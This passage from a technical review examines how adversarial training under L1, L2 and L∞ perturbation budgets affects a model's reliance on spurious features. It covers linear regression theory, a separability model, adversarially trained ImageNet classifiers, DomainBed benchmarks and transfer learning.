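What remains is to average over the data. The error $r$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \sigma_w^2$$

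This is also the ordinary loss, without an attack. The average of $|r|$ is $c_1\sigma$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.798$. Expanding the square and averaging gives $\sigma^2 + 2c_1\sigma\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$, which rearranges to

$$L(\theta) = c_2\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1-c_1^2\approx 0.363$$

Adversarial training therefore trades ordinary accuracy, measured by $\sigma$, against the size of the weights in the dual norm. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so it has no poor local minima.

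The model relies on spurious features only if they are correlated with the core features. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, earlier derived the L2 version for independent features of equal variance. In that setting, the weights that best trade off ordinary and adversarial loss are the true weights shrunk by the same factor, so a feature whose true weight is zero keeps a weight of zero.

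### Spreading the attacker's budget

If a model gives a core feature weight 1 and a spurious feature is almost a copy of it, splitting that weight equally between the two barely changes the predictions, but it may change the dual norm of the weights. The norm falls from 1 to about 0.71 for an L2 attack and to 0.5 for an L1 attack, but stays at 1 for an L∞ attack.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an L1 or L2 attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on them. The spurious features are worse predictors, but they are left unperturbed, so the model does better by using them too. The attacker must then spread the same budget over more features. An L∞ attacker, however, can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, so adding features to the model does not weaken the attack on any of them.

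Regularisation, the practice of penalising large weights, produces the same pattern. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared adversarial training with two standard methods. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated features. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, L∞ training gave almost the same weights as the lasso over a range of perturbation budgets, and L2 training closely resembled ridge regression.

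### A worked example

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5.

Take the weights (0.7, 0.25). They differ from the true weights by (−0.3, 0.25), so

$$\sigma^2 = 0.3^2 + 0.25^2 - 2(0.9)(0.3)(0.25) + 0.1^2 = 0.0275$$

The third term is negative because the spurious feature makes up for much of the missing core weight. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.166. Under an L2 attack the dual norm is √(0.7² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.743, and the adversarial loss is

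$$0.363\times 0.0275 + (0.798\times 0.166 + 0.5\times 0.743)^2 \approx 0.264$$

The best weights that use only the core feature are about (0.93, 0), with a loss of 0.322. The mixture is clearly better against this attacker. Under an L∞ attack its dual norm is 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95, which raises the loss to 0.379, so the core-only weights win. The table adds the ERM solution and the best weights against an L1 attack. Its last column gives the ordinary loss in a new domain where the correlation between the two features is −0.9:

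| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack | No attack, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), found by ERM | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| (0.7, 0.25) | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.264 | 0.379 | 0.298 |
| (0.47, 0.47) | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.960 |

The mixture (0.7, 0.25) raises the loss only slightly in the training domain, but its ordinary loss rises almost elevenfold when the correlation reverses. The equal weights then have an even higher loss of 0.960, close to the 1.01 that results from always predicting zero. The mixture (0.7, 0.25) also loses its robustness to attack in the reversed domain, where an L2 attack raises its loss to 0.76, while the loss of the core-only weights stays at 0.322.

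The weights (0.7, 0.25) are close to the true optimum under L2, which is about (0.69, 0.25). Setting the gradient of the L2 loss to zero gives the weights in the form of a ridge regression:

$$\theta = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^*, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + c_1\varepsilon\sigma/\|\theta\|_2}{1 + c_1\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2/\sigma}$$

With two features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the spurious weight is $\lambda\rho/\big((1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2\big)$. This is zero only if $\rho$ or $\lambda$ is zero, and $\lambda$ is positive for every positive budget. So under L2, even a tiny budget puts some weight on any spurious feature correlated with the core feature. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.127.

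A large enough perturbation budget drives all the weights to zero, since perturbing the input cannot change the output of a model that always predicts zero. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact threshold for a finite dataset. With unlimited data, the equivalent threshold in this example is about 1.25 for L∞, 1.68 for L2 and 2.37 for L1. Just below the L2 threshold, the weights are tiny, but the spurious weight is about 90% as large as the core weight.

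### Feature scale under L∞ attacks

The L∞ result changes if the spurious feature varies over a wider range than the core feature. If the spurious feature is multiplied by 3 and nothing else changes, the model can get the same effect from it with a third of the weight, so the attacker's budget for that feature in effect shrinks to a third. The weights (0.6, 0.11) then have an L∞ loss of about 0.282, lower than the 0.322 of the best core-only weights.

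In the two-feature case under L∞, the spurious feature gets weight only if its standard deviation $k$ satisfies $k\rho > 1$, which here means $k > 1.11$. At the best core-only weights, which are slightly smaller than the true ones, adding weight to either feature brings the same penalty per unit. The gain in accuracy is proportional to the feature's covariance with the part of the core feature that the model is still missing. This covariance is proportional to 1 for the core feature and to $k\rho$ for the spurious one.

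Moayeri and colleagues state more generally that L∞ training uses spurious features only when their scale is larger than that of the core features. But a spurious feature that correlates with several core features can be worth using even if its scale is no larger than theirs. Suppose the label depends equally on two independent core features, and a spurious feature of the same scale has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Its covariance with the part of the label missing from the prediction is proportional to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each core feature, so it gets some weight.

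For images, a feature's scale corresponds roughly to how much the pixel values change when the feature changes. Colour in Colored MNIST has a large scale, which fits Zou and Liu's finding that their adversarially trained network still relied on colour.

The area a feature covers matters under L2 but not under L∞. If $N$ pixels brighten or darken together by an amount $c$, a linear model can treat them as one feature of scale $c\sqrt{N}$ against an L2 attack, but only $c$ against an L∞ attack. Suppose a cow fills a quarter of the picture and the background has the same contrast. The background then has √3 ≈ 1.7 times the cow's scale under L2 and the same scale under L∞. Real pixels are not perfectly correlated, but this suggests that L2 training should favour backgrounds more than L∞ training does.

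### Simulations of the regression model

Moayeri and colleagues numerically minimised the adversarial loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. In the worked example, this share is about 0.11 for the weights that minimise the loss under L2 perturbations and 0.5 for those that minimise it under L1 perturbations.

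Under L1 and L2 attacks, reliance on spurious features rose with the budget and then levelled off. For L1, it levelled off at the share of features that are spurious, because a penalty on the largest weight pushes all the weights towards the same size. Under L∞ attacks with features of equal scale, the model did not use the spurious features. The two core features in this simulation are correlated at 0.8, so a spurious feature that summarises both adds little information. When the spurious features were scaled up, the model trained against L∞ attacks also relied on them, and this reliance grew with the budget.

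They then simulated a new domain by adding random noise to the coefficients that tie the spurious features to the core ones. They compared an adversarially trained model given all the features with one given only the core features. The spurious features kept their original scale for L1 and L2 attacks and were three times larger for L∞ attacks. Before the shift, either model could have the lower loss. In all three cases, the shift harmed the performance of the model with all the features more.

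These simulations confirm the formula, but they cannot show that adversarial training ever reduces reliance on spurious features, because ERM does not rely on them at all in this model. Classifiers trained with ERM on real images do rely on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues also tested image classifiers, and in some of them L∞ training seemed to reduce that reliance below the level seen with ERM. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain this reduction.

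### A model in which ERM uses the spurious feature

To explain reduced reliance on spurious features, a theory needs imperfect core features, so that ERM gains from using spurious ones. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) analyses ordinary training in such a model, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) adds adversarial perturbations.

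The label $y$ is now a class, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A core attribute always equals $y$. A spurious attribute equals $y$ with probability $\zeta$ in training and 0.5 at test time, so it is useless in the test domain. In Waterbirds, for example, $\zeta$ is about 0.95.

The classifier does not observe these attributes directly. It sees two noisy features, and feature $n$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$, depending on whether its attribute is 1 or −1. The separability of the feature is

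$$m_n = \mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is its covariance. For a feature that is a single number with variance 1, $m_n$ is just $\mu_n^2$. A separability of 1 lets a classifier recover the attribute 84% of the time, and a separability of 4 does so 98% of the time. The subscript 1 refers to the core feature and 2 to the spurious one.

Since the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature is a helpful second clue in the training domain. Wang and Wang show that the most accurate linear classifier has weights $\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1$ on the core feature and $\tau\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2$ on the spurious one, where $\tau$ solves

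$$\tau = \tanh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta} - \frac{m_1m_2\tau}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\Big)$$

If $\zeta$ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and so is $\tau$. As $\zeta$ rises, $\tau$ rises towards 1. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracy in the balanced test domain is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\Big(\frac{m_1+\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\Big) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\Big(\frac{m_1-\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\Big)$$

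The first term covers examples where the spurious attribute agrees with the label, and the second covers those where it does not.

Test accuracy depends strongly on how separable the features are. In simulations with $\zeta$ = 0.999, Wang and Wang report a test accuracy of 52.8% for $m_1$ = 2 and $m_2$ = 5, 82.7% when both are 5, and 97.0% for $m_1$ = 5 and $m_2$ = 2. Solving the equations gives 57%, 83% and 94%, which follow the same order but span a somewhat narrower range. If the spurious feature is much easier to separate than the core feature and $\zeta$ is close to 1, several classifiers can be equally good, with some relying on the core feature and others on the spurious one.

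### The two-stage stand-in

Standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the classifier changes, which makes the final weights hard to derive. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the clean data.
2. Perturb every training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin for the correct class.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed data.
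4. Test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious attribute is useless.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, step 2 moves an example from $z$ to $z - \varepsilon y\Delta$. Under L∞ this is an FGSM step, which moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$. Under L2, $\Delta$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, so coordinates with large weights move furthest. For a fair comparison, the L2 budget is multiplied by the square root of the number of coordinates. All examples in a class move by the same vector, so the Gaussian clusters keep their shape and only their centres shift.

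If the core and spurious features are each a single number with variance 1, then for the class $y$ = 1 the core feature has an average of $\mu_1$. The spurious feature has an average of $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because it points to the wrong class in a share $1-\zeta$ of the examples. An L∞ perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both averages, so it removes a larger share of the smaller one. As a rough guide, L∞ perturbations should reduce spurious reliance when $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ is smaller than $\mu_1$, and increase it when it is larger. An L2 perturbation instead causes the largest reduction in the average of the feature with the larger weight, which is usually the core feature when the correlation is moderate.

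Wang, Pan and Wang map the effects for $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ between 0.5 and 3 with a budget of 0.01. They find that L∞ perturbations improve test accuracy in two regimes:

- The spurious correlation is moderate. The improvement then covers a broad range of separabilities.
- The spurious correlation is strong, but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one ($m_1 > m_2$).

If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is the easier one, both L2 and L∞ perturbations can lower test accuracy.

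A larger budget makes the effects easier to see. For an L∞ budget of 0.1 and the matching L2 budget of 0.14, the equations give the following test accuracies in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the spurious weight divided by the core weight:

| $\zeta$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Clean training | After L2 perturbation | After L∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 (0.21) | 82.9 (0.23) | 83.4 (0.18) |
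| 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 96.4 (0.35) | 96.3 (0.36) | 96.5 (0.33) |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 63.0 (0.89) | 57.8 (1.27) | 57.9 (1.26) |

In the first row, the L∞ perturbation removes 25% of the average spurious signal but only 10% of the core signal. In the last row, it removes 6% of the spurious signal and 10% of the core signal. The gains from L∞ in this model are real but small, at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in these settings, while the loss in the last row is about 5 points.

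Wang, Pan and Wang also ran experiments on simulated data with two features and linear classifiers. Both the two-stage procedure and adversarial training with new perturbations at every step gave the pattern that the theory predicts. The second result suggests that the regimes are not a product of the simplification. The L2 maps also contained scattered improvements that the theory does not predict, and Wang, Pan and Wang attribute these to noise. That explanation is plausible because the effects are so small, but noise also makes the exact borders of the regimes uncertain.

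The stand-in becomes less faithful as the budget grows. Each example moves against its own label, so the shift carries information about the label. With $\zeta$ = 0.7, $m_1 = m_2$ = 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, the shift outweighs the average spurious signal of 0.4, and the second classifier gives the spurious feature a negative weight. In standard adversarial training, the attacker would respond to a negative weight by reversing the perturbation, which would remove the advantage of that weight.

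### Limits of the linear theory

Both analyses put the core and spurious features in separate coordinates. This is reasonable for an animal and its background, which occupy different pixels, but Moayeri and colleagues point out that other spurious features, such as colour, may be mixed with the core features. Such mixing matters less for L2 attacks, because rotating the coordinates does not change the length of the weight vector, but it can reverse the conclusion for L∞ attacks.

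Whether L∞ training ignores spurious features of equal scale depends on how the features are laid out in the pixels. In the regression example, suppose that the model sees two pixels, one containing the sum of the core and spurious features divided by √2 and the other containing their difference divided by √2. Weights of $a$ on the core feature and $b$ on the spurious one then correspond to pixel weights of $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, whose absolute values add up to √2 times the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$. Apart from the factor √2, this is the penalty for an L1 attack on separate features, which favours spurious reliance most. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the best weights are now about 0.45 on each feature, with a loss of 0.305, compared with 0.566 for the best core-only weights.

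The regression analysis also assumes unlimited data, whereas large networks often have more weights than training examples. Ribeiro and colleagues show that when a linear model has more weights than examples, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly as long as the budget is below a threshold. Of the weights that fit perfectly, it picks those with the smallest dual norm. For L2 attacks, these are the same weights that ridge regression approaches as its penalty goes to zero. Raising the budget therefore has no effect on spurious reliance until it crosses the threshold, after which the weights can change abruptly. In most of their simulations, the threshold rose with the number of features per example.

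The main gap in the separability analysis is the lack of tests on real data. Wang, Pan and Wang used only synthetic data, because researchers can control the strength of a correlation in a dataset of photographs but can hardly measure or adjust the separability of its features. Earlier work on ordinary training provides some indirect support. Wang and Wang estimated $m_1$ and $m_2$ from a deep network's test accuracy at $\zeta$ = 0.9 and 0.999, then predicted its accuracy at other values of $\zeta$. The predictions closely followed the measured accuracy of ResNet and VGG networks on versions of Waterbirds and CIFAR-10. This suggests that $m_1$ and $m_2$ can describe how a deep network responds to a spurious correlation, but nobody has shown that they also predict how it responds to adversarial training.

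A linear model also only sets weights on given features, whereas a network learns its features and may learn a simple spurious feature and a complicated core feature at different times. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses such a case under ordinary training. The core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear model can represent, and the spurious feature is simpler. The two features interact during training, and when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature. Adversarial perturbations would affect the network during this interaction, and the linear formulas do not describe that process.

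## How adversarially trained image classifiers perform under domain shift

The linear theory predicts that L2 training raises reliance on spurious features, and that L∞ training does so only under some conditions. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on deep networks, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Their L2 models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did in nearly every test, while their L∞ models gave mixed results. On domain generalisation benchmarks, the effects are smaller and go in both directions.

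### The 20 models

The models are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, each trained at five L2 budgets and five L∞ budgets with three steps of PGD per image. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had trained and published them for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Adversarial training lowered their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, in per cent, as follows:

| L2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | L∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
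|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 69.8 | 75.8 | None (ERM) | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 0.5/255 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 1/255 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 2/255 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 4/255 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 8/255 | 42.1 | 54.5 |

This loss makes the rest of the study harder to interpret, because a model that recognises fewer objects will also do worse in a new domain, whatever features it uses. Comparing L2 and L∞ models of the same network partly avoids this problem. Their clean accuracy differs by at most 3.5 points in any row of the table, so it can hardly explain a difference between the two norms.

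### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

Moayeri and colleagues first compared two kinds of shift. The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage both the object and the background but leave the correlation between them intact, whereas ObjectNet breaks it by showing objects in unexpected rooms. To account for the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, the researchers divided each model's accuracy on the shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly the same for all the models on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. From this, the researchers conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

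The ratio is an imperfect correction, however. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on ImageNet and 35% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.47. If a weaker ordinary model scored 60% on ImageNet and lost the same 40 points, its ratio would be 0.33, even if it used backgrounds in the same way. A cleaner control would be a set of ordinary models with the same low ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ones. ObjectNet also varies the camera angle, which changes the object's visible shape as well as its surroundings.

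The ImageNet-C result is hard to reconcile with that of Yi and colleagues. A constant ratio means that accuracy on corrupted images fell along with clean accuracy, whereas Yi and colleagues found that L2 training more than doubled accuracy on corrupted images. They tested at the highest severity, where noise harms ordinary models most, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Swapped backgrounds

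ImageNet-9 provides a more direct measure, the background gap, which is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same (backgrounds from the same class) minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand (backgrounds from random classes). Objects in both sets are pasted onto their backgrounds, so any damage from the pasting affects both scores. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the nine broad ones without retraining the models.

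Nine of the ten L2 models had a wider background gap than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten L∞ models did, as expected if L∞ training had no consistent effect. The gap tended to grow with the budget. The contrast with ordinary models is sharper when the gap is expressed as a share of accuracy on Mixed-Same. This share was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 5, against 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

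Lower clean accuracy could produce a difference of this size by itself. Suppose a model recognises the object in 80% of the pictures and classifies the rest from the background. Suppose also that these background-based predictions are right half of the time when the background fits the class, and one time in nine when the background is random. Accuracy is then 90% on Mixed-Same and 82% on Mixed-Rand, a relative drop of 8.6%. If training reduced object recognition to 60% and changed nothing else, the two accuracies would be 80% and 64%, a relative drop of 19%. The second model does worse on new backgrounds because it classifies more pictures from the background, even though training did not make it favour the background over objects it can recognise.

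The L∞ models lost as much clean accuracy as the L2 models, and slightly more in most rows, yet fewer of them had wider gaps. Lost accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two. One possible explanation from the theory is that an L2 attacker has to spread its budget over more features when the model also uses the background.

For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They then measured how much higher accuracy was on birds with the usual background than on birds with the unusual one. This gap was wider than the ordinary model's for all ten L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models.

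This experiment used adversarial training on ImageNet, before the network was given any Waterbirds images, so the wider gap must come from the frozen features. These features may carry less information about the bird but still plenty about the scene. Differences between bird species are often small and local, so a perturbation can erase them more easily than it can turn a lake into a forest. In Wang, Pan and Wang's terms, the core feature would have lost separability relative to the spurious one. No one has measured separability in these networks, so this explanation remains a guess.

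The L2 results also held in other architectures. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on ten adversarially trained WideResNet-50 networks, and on five further architectures at an L2 budget of 3. On ImageNet-9, the WideResNet trained at an L2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinary model's. Some of the L∞ WideResNets, however, had smaller gaps than the ordinary model.

### Noise on the object or on the background

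Another way to test which parts of an image a model relies on is to add noise to one part. Moayeri and colleagues did this with RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet images sorted into ten broad classes, with the object outlined in each. They added noise to the object alone, then to the background alone, and compared the accuracies. If a model scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, the 20-point gap shows that it relies more on the object.

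Adversarially trained models resist noise of any kind, which would shrink this gap even if the training didn't change which features they use. The score, relative foreground sensitivity, corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest one possible at the same average accuracy. At an average of 70%, the two accuracies could be at most 60 points apart (100% and 40%), so a 20-point gap gives a score of 20/60, or 0.33. A lower score means the background matters relatively more.

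Relative core sensitivity applies the same calculation to Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core regions of each picture with a soft mask. It can be measured without retraining the model, while the RIVAL10 score requires training a new final layer for the ten classes.

Both scores fell as the budget rose under L2 training, but only the RIVAL10 score fell under L∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the spurious features explains this difference. The ten classes of RIVAL10 tend to have very different backgrounds, so an attacker needs a large change to make one background look like another's. Among 1,000 classes, many have similar backgrounds, so a small change is enough and relying on the background gives less protection against L∞ attacks. This explanation follows from the linear theory, but Moayeri and colleagues did not measure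 the scale of the backgrounds in either dataset. The two scores also differ because of the retrained final layer.

### A colour cue that survives an attack

If spurious features help a model to withstand attacks, then adding one to a dataset should make models trained on it more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

1. They gave most pictures from the first five classes a red tint and most from the other five a green tint, by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.
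2. They gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint. In the strongest version there were 19 pictures with the usual tint for every one without it.
3. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these pictures in the ordinary way, with no perturbations.
4. They attacked the networks on test pictures that had the same tints in the same proportions.

The tint only narrows ten classes down to five, but it raised clean accuracy, and it helped more when the correlation was stronger. Under attack, the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as without an attack. Using brighter and darker pictures instead of tints gave the same pattern.

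The likely reason is that the tint is too large for an attack of ordinary strength to remove, whereas such an attack could remove fine detail. A tint of 0.25 is about eight times 8/255, the largest L∞ budget in the ImageNet suite. Background correlations had a similar effect on ImageNet-9. Models fine-tuned and tested on Mixed-Same were more accurate than models fine-tuned and tested on Mixed-Rand, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack.

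Earlier work often attributed a network's vulnerability to attack to spurious features, but these experiments show that some spurious features reduce that vulnerability and that adversarial training can benefit from them. The experiments did not test performance in a new domain, because the tints indicated the same classes at test time as in training. If the tints were swapped, the same networks would presumably do badly with or without an attack.

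### Scores on domain generalisation benchmarks

The models in that study learned from a single source, ImageNet, and most of the tests isolate the background. DomainBed asks a more practical question, namely whether adversarial training on several domains raises accuracy on another one. Xin and colleagues ran four existing forms of adversarial training through it, as baselines for a method of their own. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

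| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 42.6 ± 0.9 |
| Per-example | 57.9 ± 0.4 | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.3 |
| UAT | 58.7 ± 2.3 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |
| WRM | 57.9 ± 3.3 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 80.4 ± 0.0 | 26.1 ± 1.5 |
| ADA | 56.3 ± 0.4 | 69.5 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 41.2 ± 0.7 |

Per-example adversarial training used ten steps of PGD under an L2 budget. UAT applies the same perturbation to all the training data. WRM and ADA are the two methods derived from distributionally robust optimisation. Xin and colleagues selected models on the test domain for Colored MNIST, on a separate validation domain for NICO, and on the training domains for the other two datasets.

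Adversarial training scores higher than ERM in only two of the 16 comparisons: per-example training on PACS and UAT on Colored MNIST. UAT's lead of 0.2 points is far smaller than its error bar. If the ± figures are standard errors over repeated runs, as is usual with DomainBed, per-example training trails ERM by about the combined error of the two scores on NICO, and by only slightly more than the combined error on Colored MNIST. Its gain on PACS is about two and a half times the combined error, but Xin and colleagues took the ERM figures from earlier papers. Their own ERM runs on PACS averaged 80.6%, so the gain is either 0.5 or 1.4 points, depending on the baseline. The gap between the two sets of ERM runs also shows that the printed errors leave out some of the variation.

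WRM and ADA perform poorly. ADA scores below ERM on all four datasets, and WRM loses 16.5 points on Terra Incognita. Volpi and colleagues reported gains for ADA, but they trained on a single domain, where artificial variety can help more than it can with three. WRM's drop looks like a tuning problem. Its guarantee covers only small perturbations, and the penalty weights searched, from about 0.3 to 3, may have allowed much larger ones on natural photographs.

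UAT gave no protection against the reversed correlation in Colored MNIST, but this is not visible in the average scores. Xin and colleagues report UAT and ERM scores separately for each held-out domain. In the reversed domain, UAT scored 29.0% and ERM 30.0%, even when models were selected on that domain. When models were selected on the training domains, both scored 10.0%, the same as a classifier that uses only colour.

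Wang and colleagues, who proposed MAT and LDAT, compared per-example training with ERM twice. They first ran both methods with one fixed set of hyperparameters and a budget of 0.1. Then they ran a random search with six or eight draws per dataset, in which the budget stayed at 0.1 except on Colored MNIST. The next table shows how many points per-example training gained or lost relative to ERM in each comparison:

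| Comparison | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | −0.6 | −1.6 | +0.5 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed settings | – | −2.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 | about +1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, random search | +1.0 | −3.5 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +1.8 | – |

With fixed settings, the average gain over four datasets was 0.1 points. With random search, both methods averaged 63.9% across the five scores. The two Colored MNIST entries are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues tested only on the reversed domain. On that domain, per-example training scored 29.1% and ERM 28.1%, each with an error of 1.5. Wang and colleagues also ran ADA on NICO with fewer inner steps than usual, and it scored 66.6% against 73.2% for ERM.

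### Gains and losses by type of shift

The average of 0.1 points includes gains from per-example training in all three comparisons on PACS, where diversity shift dominates, and losses in all three on NICO, which has the largest measured correlation shift of the datasets with real photographs. The losses on NICO are consistent, but none is large compared with its error bars. Xin and colleagues suggest that separate perturbations for each example miss what the pictures in a domain have in common. The perturbations may then disturb the core features, which would do the most harm when the classifier can rely on a spurious feature instead.

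That account is plausible, but the PACS and NICO experiments also differ in how the networks were initialised. Both papers used networks pretrained on ImageNet for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, but trained from scratch on NICO because many of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. A network that has to learn its features from a small dataset, under perturbation, may learn them less well. Running per-example training on NICO with a pretrained network would separate the two explanations, though with some contamination from ImageNet. The two papers also share two authors, and both use per-example training as a baseline that the new method is supposed to beat.

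The gains on PACS came from tiny perturbation budgets. Xin and colleagues searched L2 budgets between 0.01 and 0.1, and Wang and colleagues used 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of size 0.1 changes each value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The smallest L2 budget in the ImageNet suite is two and a half times larger. Zou and Liu used an L∞ budget of 4/255, which permits an L2 distance of about 6, and found that accuracy on PACS fell by 15.5 points. So per-example training helps a little on PACS when it hardly alters the images, perhaps because it acts as a mild regulariser and not, as originally hoped, because perturbed photographs can stand in for sketches.

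The favourable results outside image classification also come from diversity shift. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses BirdSet, a benchmark whose training recordings are each aimed at one bird and whose test recordings come from unattended microphones. The adversarial perturbations target either the model's output or its internal embedding. The shift consists mostly of new background noise and overlapping calls, so it is closer to the image corruptions that adversarial training handles well than to a reversed correlation.

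### Transfer after fine-tuning

The strongest evidence in favour of adversarially trained networks comes from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another. Salman and colleagues took ImageNet networks with and without L2 adversarial training to 12 other datasets. In fixed-feature transfer they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its last layer of features. In full-network transfer they retrained all the weights. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

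| Dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all 12 datasets, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and without them the average falls from 5.2 points to 2.7. When the whole network was retrained, the average gain was 0.8 points. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

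Salman and colleagues searched for the best perturbation budget for each dataset, then used new random seeds for the final scores so that selecting the best run would not inflate them. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. They suspected that image resolution explained the difference, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and, even when enlarged to ImageNet size, lack the fine detail that a robust network would miss. When they shrank the other datasets' images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the budget much as it did for CIFAR.

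Among six architectures trained with a perturbation budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10. This suggests that robustness helps transfer while the accompanying loss of accuracy hurts it, and that the best budget balances the two effects.

Transfer learning experiments don't measure out-of-distribution generalisation, because fine-tuning uses labelled examples from the new dataset. If an ImageNet network relies on grass to recognise cows, the new labels can correct this as long as the features contain the necessary information. A classifier tested on an unseen domain has no new labels to learn from and must use its existing weights. The test images in a transfer experiment also come from the same source as the fine-tuning images, so any spurious correlation in that source still holds at test time, and relying on it still raises accuracy.

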